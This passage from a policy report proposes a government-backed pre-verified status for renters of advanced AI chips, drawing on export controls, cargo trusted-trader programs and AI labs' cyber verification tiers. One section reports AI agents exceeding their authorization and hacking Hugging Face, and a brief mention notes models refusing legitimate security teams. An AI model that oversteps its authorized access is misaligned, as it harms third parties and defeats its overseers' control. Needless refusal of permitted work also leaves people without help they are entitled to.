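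Customers look elsewhere when one location comes under scrutiny. The White House said in 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had used restricted Nvidia chips at a facility in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that Moonshot then held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more such chips in Europe. Foreign governments may also object. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

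The United States does control the supply of chips, because nearly all the best ones depend on American technology. Data centers abroad need these chips, and the seller can set conditions before shipping them, much as American importers set conditions for their foreign suppliers under CTPAT.

BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, said the Southeast Asian countries were hubs for moving chips on to China or renting them to Chinese labs, and that other such markets were not on the list. Nvidia has reportedly told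 its cloud partners verbally that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, but it has not confirmed this. It also requires new partners in Southeast Asia to install software that tracks their chips.

The rented capacity is also concentrated. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspection would therefore be fairly simple if Malaysia agreed to it, although researchers are more likely to miss small or hidden sites than big ones.

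The leverage is weaker over chips already delivered, because the main threat against an operator that ignores the rule is to deny it more chips. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk's model suggests that blocking each additional tenth of China's rented compute would delay China's most advanced computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

### Agents on an approved account

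Approved companies increasingly give work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI went beyond what the company had authorized and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Vetting OpenAI as a customer would not have prevented this. The research group METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

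The closest cargo parallel to an honest customer with a misbehaving AI agent is an honest company with a corrupt employee. Trusted-trader programs hold the company responsible for its controls and suspend it if those controls fail, and a compute program could do the same. A cargo company can also fire a corrupt worker, and the risk of prison may deter the next one, but neither works on software. A compute program would therefore have to rely on limiting what agents can do and monitoring them closely while they run.

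### Where compute is easier to supervise

Cargo programs cover thousands of companies, and the known-shipper program covers hundreds of thousands, but very few customers rent thousands of advanced chips at once. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects the remote-access rule to add only about a hundred license applications a year, few enough that officials could investigate each customer properly.

Having a few very large customers also creates a conflict of interest. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and a provider in that position could ruin itself by reporting its main customer. To address this, Macquarie required Nscale, as a condition of its loan, to monitor how Spring used the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations". Nscale expects Spring's share of revenue to fall below 20 percent as Nscale signs larger contracts with Western companies.

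Providers can also watch their customers continuously. Customs may not revisit a trusted trader for years, but a provider has to meter usage to bill its customers. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used do not measurably slow the customer's work. If a company approved for a small research project suddenly ran all its chips day and night, the provider could ask about it that same week.

Finally, a cloud provider can withdraw a customer's access remotely, whereas the United States can't retrieve a machine that an American company has shipped to a factory in China. After US officials expressed concerns in 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic shut off access to two of its AI models after the Commerce Department said it needed a license to provide them to foreign nationals, according to IAPS.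 That case concerned finished models rather than rented chips, but a provider can shut off access to either remotely. However, closing an account does not recover a model that the customer has already downloaded.

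## How a program for pre-verified compute customers could work

Most published proposals for checking compute customers leave the vetting to each provider, and AI companies have built their own systems for verifying users of their most sensitive features. Neither fully provides a government-backed status that several providers can rely on, but together with the shipping and trade programs, they suggest how to create one.

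### Proposals for checking compute customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require checks on anyone using enough compute to train a leading AI model. The provider would count the customer's chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and convert them into a total number of operations. Warnings would go off at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

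The provider would collect the customer's company registration papers and identify its directors and anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would report customers who matched a government high-risk profile, such as those whose source of funds was unclear. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or stop service.

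Egan and Heim took the idea from banking. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then tried harder to evade the rules, such as by splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A compute customer could likewise split a project among providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information. They warn that antitrust law may restrict this, and suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

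*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim co-wrote, also describes penalties milder than closing an account. A provider could stop one suspicious job, give the customer access to fewer chips, or impose a fine.

Later work has mostly extended this approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have regulators inspect providers' customer records and usage logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, which would flag a furniture exporter that wanted to train a language model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would limit the most capable AI systems to users with a legitimate need and tie every use to an accountable party.

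*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes customer verification by cloud and compute providers as inconsistent, so one provider would have little reason to rely on another's checks.

### Verified users at AI laboratories

The AI companies' programs control access to models rather than chips. Leading models can find and exploit software flaws, so developers make them refuse many requests to do so. By August 2026, the models were also refusing requests from many legitimate security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

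OpenAI began verifying security professionals with automated identity checks in February 2026 and later added more demanding levels, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels.

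| Level | Who may apply | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organizations and individuals | Its identity, its security work, and basic account security |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Also background checks on staff, and proof that it tests systems for a living or has its own testing team |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Also authority to test critical systems such as power grids, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet |
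| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organizations and individuals | Its identity and its defensive work; individuals also need a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | A separate application with stronger verification |

Both companies also set rules for customers after approval. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organization, and an organization that exceeds the limit loses access everywhere until it is back within the limit. OpenAI forbids customers to resell their access or share it with outsiders. A status that is only a number can be lent to others, and these rules, along with the security key, make it harder to lend out an approved account.

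Anthropic's program is the closest existing model for a pre-verified compute customer. An approved organization can link its accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft and use its approved level there too, so one review applies across several clouds. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

But one company sets the standard, vets the applicants and decides whom to remove. Anthropic may withdraw access for policy violations at any time in its "sole discretion". A government agency shouldn't have that power over a customer's entire supply of compute. Anthropic also generally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, whereas a compute provider usually can't read what its customers are doing. Even with such monitoring, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

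Outsiders have little information for judging how well the vetting works. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave a small group full access to the hacking abilities of its Astra model. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

Verified access for biologists is less developed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers review a statement of intended use, much as universities review dangerous experiments. It also cites US guidance that companies selling synthetic DNA should confirm that buyers are legitimate scientists. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions a model refuses, recommends opening some restricted material to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them. It notes that nobody has yet systematically used institutional affiliation to verify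 AI users in this field.

### Three ways to divide the work

A government could base a compute program on any of three existing models. In all three, the state sets the standard and keeps the list of approved participants, but who does the checking varies.

| Task | Providers vouch, as for known shippers | The state vets, as in CTPAT and the VEU program | Private bodies check and the state decides, as with EU cargo validators and PreCheck |
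|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Government | Government | Government, which also approves the private bodies |
| Vet the applicant | The first provider to rent to the customer | A government agency | A private body gathers the evidence, and an agency checks its own records and decides |
| Keep the list | Government | Government | Government |
| Rely on it | Other providers | All participating providers | All participating providers |
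| Re-check members | The provider that vouched | The agency, by visiting | A private body visits and reports to the agency |
| Remove members | The agency, mostly on providers' reports | The agency | The agency |

Letting providers vouch for their customers is quick and cheap, since they already have customers' names, payment details and log-in locations. This approach could cover tens of thousands of small customers. But as with known shippers, the next provider would learn only that another provider once approved the customer. The vouching provider also has a financial interest in approving the customer, especially if, like Nscale, it depends on one tenant.

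State vetting suits a small number of very large customers. An agency can consult records that no provider can see, and a customer it rejects can't turn to another participating provider. However, CTPAT shows that an agency may grant benefits long before it has time to verify anything. The VEU program shows that a foreign government may also block inspections, and that a new administration may withdraw the status from companies that broke no rules.

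Private organizations can inspect abroad at the customer's invitation, and using them lets a program grow without a large government payroll. Inspectors have a conflict of interest when applicants choose and pay them, which the agency could reduce by assigning the inspector and charging a standard fee. The agency would still have to persuade AI companies to admit outsiders, which few importers were willing to do in CTPAT's trial in China.

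A mixture seems best for compute. The agency would decide on every large customer, private inspectors would visit those abroad, and providers would vouch for customers that need only a few hundred chips.

### How many customers and how many officials

The workload depends mostly on the threshold. If a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. Completing a training run of 10^26 operations in that time, the level at which the Biden administration wanted developers to report, would therefore take about 32,000 chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates around 60,000 H100s, which implies that each chip delivers about half as much.

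The table uses the faster rate and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold in operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 32 | $139,000 |

Very few customers can spend $139 million on one training run, but many universities and startups can spend $139,000. There appears to be no public count of customers at any of these levels, though reasonable guesses are a few dozen worldwide at 10^26 and a thousand or more at 10^24.

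ByteDance's subsidiary Spring, which rented 2,304 chips in Norway, doesn't fit Egan and Heim's expectation that most customers would be either well above a high threshold or nowhere near it. Even if each chip delivered 10^15 operations a second, Spring would need about 500 days to reach 10^26 operations. But it would have exceeded the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule, equivalent to 758 H100s, from the first day.

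A program should count both the chips a customer has at one time and the operations it performs over a year. *Governing Through the Cloud* also recommends measuring both, because a customer could start training a model at one provider and continue at another.

CTPAT has about 70 members per employee, but it revisits them only every four years. An AI company can change its plans in weeks, so yearly visits would make more sense for compute customers. Customs once assumed that a specialist could complete 20 visits a year, and at that rate the program would need one specialist for every 20 customers.

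| Pre-verified customers | Staff at CTPAT's ratio | Inspectors for yearly visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 143 | 500 |

The last column does not include the staff who would process applications, investigate alerts and hear appeals. For comparison, the 2024 federal budget funded 350 staff at FinCEN, the Treasury unit that enforces the anti-money-laundering rules, according to Egan and Heim. An agency could probably manage 1,000 customers itself, but with 10,000 it would have to leave most of the checking to providers or private inspectors.

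### A university laboratory at two providers

Suppose a laboratory at a Canadian university wants 1,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model of protein structures. It plans to rent 600 from one provider and 400 from another. Neither order alone would reach a threshold of 758 chips, but the combined order would, and neither provider would know that it did without a shared list.

1. The university applies, because the laboratory is not a legal entity. It names the members of its governing board, the project's funders and the six researchers who may start jobs. The laboratory describes the project, and the university's own review committee signs the description.
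2. The agency checks the names against its records and compares the project with the laboratory's publications. A private inspector visits to see how the laboratory protects its accounts and whether anyone else can use them.
3. The agency grants the status for a year, with a limit of 1,200 chips at a time and 5 × 10^24 operations in total. Each researcher gets a physical security key.
4. The first provider looks up the university's number, confirms that the status is valid and records an order for 600 chips. The second sees that the laboratory may rent up to 600 more, but not who supplies the rest.
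5. Both providers report the laboratory's chip-hours to the list. The project will use about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, so the system sends a routine warning at half the annual limit, on about day 72.

Even after approval, the laboratory may not be able to start work. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined 15 publicly documented ways academics get access to leading AI, and traced the process at one US university. She calls the distance between winning access and having permission to use it the "authorization gap". Six programs did not specify how long access lasted, and between five and seven did not specify who was liable. These counts come from two rounds of AI-assisted coding of public terms, and private contracts may be clearer. Still, a compute program should require the university to settle who signs and who is liable before the program grants the status.

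On day 40, the second provider notices that one researcher's account is running an unfamiliar job from another country. Someone has stolen a laptop that was still logged in. The provider stops the job, blocks downloads from the account and alerts the agency.

The agency suspends the university's status the same day. It notifies the university, both providers and any foreign government that recognizes the status. Other providers see the suspension if they look up the number. The notice specifies which activities must stop but omits the evidence, which might be wrong or confidential. The record lists the reason as "suspected stolen access" so that nobody mistakes the university for a smuggler.

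The main training run at the first provider has nothing to do with the thief, but the agency can't know that yet. Deleting everything could destroy 40 days of an honest laboratory's work, but letting the run finish could reward a dishonest one. The provider can avoid both outcomes by pausing the run, saving the partly trained model and preventing anyone from downloading it. If the laboratory is innocent, it can resume training from the saved copy.

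Even a pause is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 600 idle chips would cost the laboratory $28,800 a day, or about $5.2 million over the 180 days allowed for a ruling on a CTPAT appeal. The laboratory could give up the chips instead, but then it might wait months for replacements.

The agency should therefore explain the suspension within two days and decide within ten whether to lift it. The university could then appeal to a panel outside the agency, whose members could read classified evidence that the university may not see. No suspension should last more than 15 days without the panel's consent. Most customs programs allow much more time, but the agency would have few cases and could usually get the providers' records within hours.

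According to the logs, the thief reached only one account. The agency cancels the researcher's old key and restores the university's status after four days. It then tells everyone it had notified of the suspension that it has been lifted. The inspector returns a month later.

If the laboratory itself had sold the access, the agency would revoke its status and the provider would keep the saved model as evidence. Other laboratories at the university might be blameless, so the agency should be able to penalize one laboratory without penalizing the others. The conditions for validated data centers similarly allowed revocation in one country or worldwide, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*.

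### What the status should offer

A voluntary program needs benefits that customers can't get by staying out. Four seem practical:

- **Faster provisioning.** A provider could open a large account within two days, because it would only need to confirm the status and the identity of the people logging in.
- **Higher quotas.** The limit on chips could rise after a site visit, much as CTPAT's benefits increase with its tiers.
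- **Fewer licenses.** BIS could accept pre-verified status as proof of who owns a customer, which would simplify the inquiries that chip sellers must make under the November 2026 rule. Companies with Chinese parents would still need permission, but one annual license could cover several providers, much as TSMC's license covers several suppliers.
- **Limited liability.** If the agency wrongly approved a customer, the government should not punish a provider for relying on that approval. The provider would qualify only if it had checked the list that day, kept monitoring the account and reported anything suspicious.

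Providers would probably value the last benefit most. It could also make them careless, so the protection must not cover warnings that they ignored.

Every pre-verified customer should still face several checks. The provider would confirm who was logging in, check names against sanctions lists and compare usage with the declared project. The agency would audit some members at random, however good their record. A customer would need separate approval to sublet chips, as Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm uses its tools for clients.

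The agency should also collect evidence on whether the vetting works. The customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have made providers report each year how often they failed to verify a customer and how they resolved each case, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For pre-verified customers, the agency could publish the number of approvals, refusals, suspensions and successful appeals. If its random audits covered other large customers at the same rate, it could also compare the two groups, which CTPAT has never done properly.

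### Small firms and newcomers

Egan and Heim argued that the burden of their scheme would fall only on companies that could afford it. This is plausible with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold of 10^24 would include startups with a dozen employees and no compliance department. For them, an inspection and several weeks' delay might matter more than the price of renting the compute.

Newcomers also lack a history. Anthropic has an easier route for small security-testing firms without formal accreditation, but it still requires at least a year in business, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An honest startup founded three months ago would fail, while a criminal could meet the age requirement by registering a company and waiting a year.

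A provisional status would be fairer. A new company could start with 200 chips after an identity and ownership check, then get more if its usage matched its plans. An investor or university could sponsor the company. Sponsors that repeatedly vouched for bad customers would lose their own standing. Fees should rise with the number of chips. The agency could accept security certificates that a firm already holds.

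Rejected applicants should also get reasons and a chance to correct mistakes. Anthropic lets its rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps an honest firm that submitted incomplete paperwork. Reapplying also gives a criminal group more chances to learn what gets approved, so the agency should link repeated applications from the same owners and examine them together.

The greatest danger for small firms is that a voluntary status becomes compulsory in practice, as some companies found with CTPAT. Providers might refuse customers who aren't on the list because that's easier than checking them. The government could require providers to offer an ordinary route with a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and bar them from demanding the status for orders below the threshold. Small providers would need help with that route, since they have the fewest people to investigate customers.
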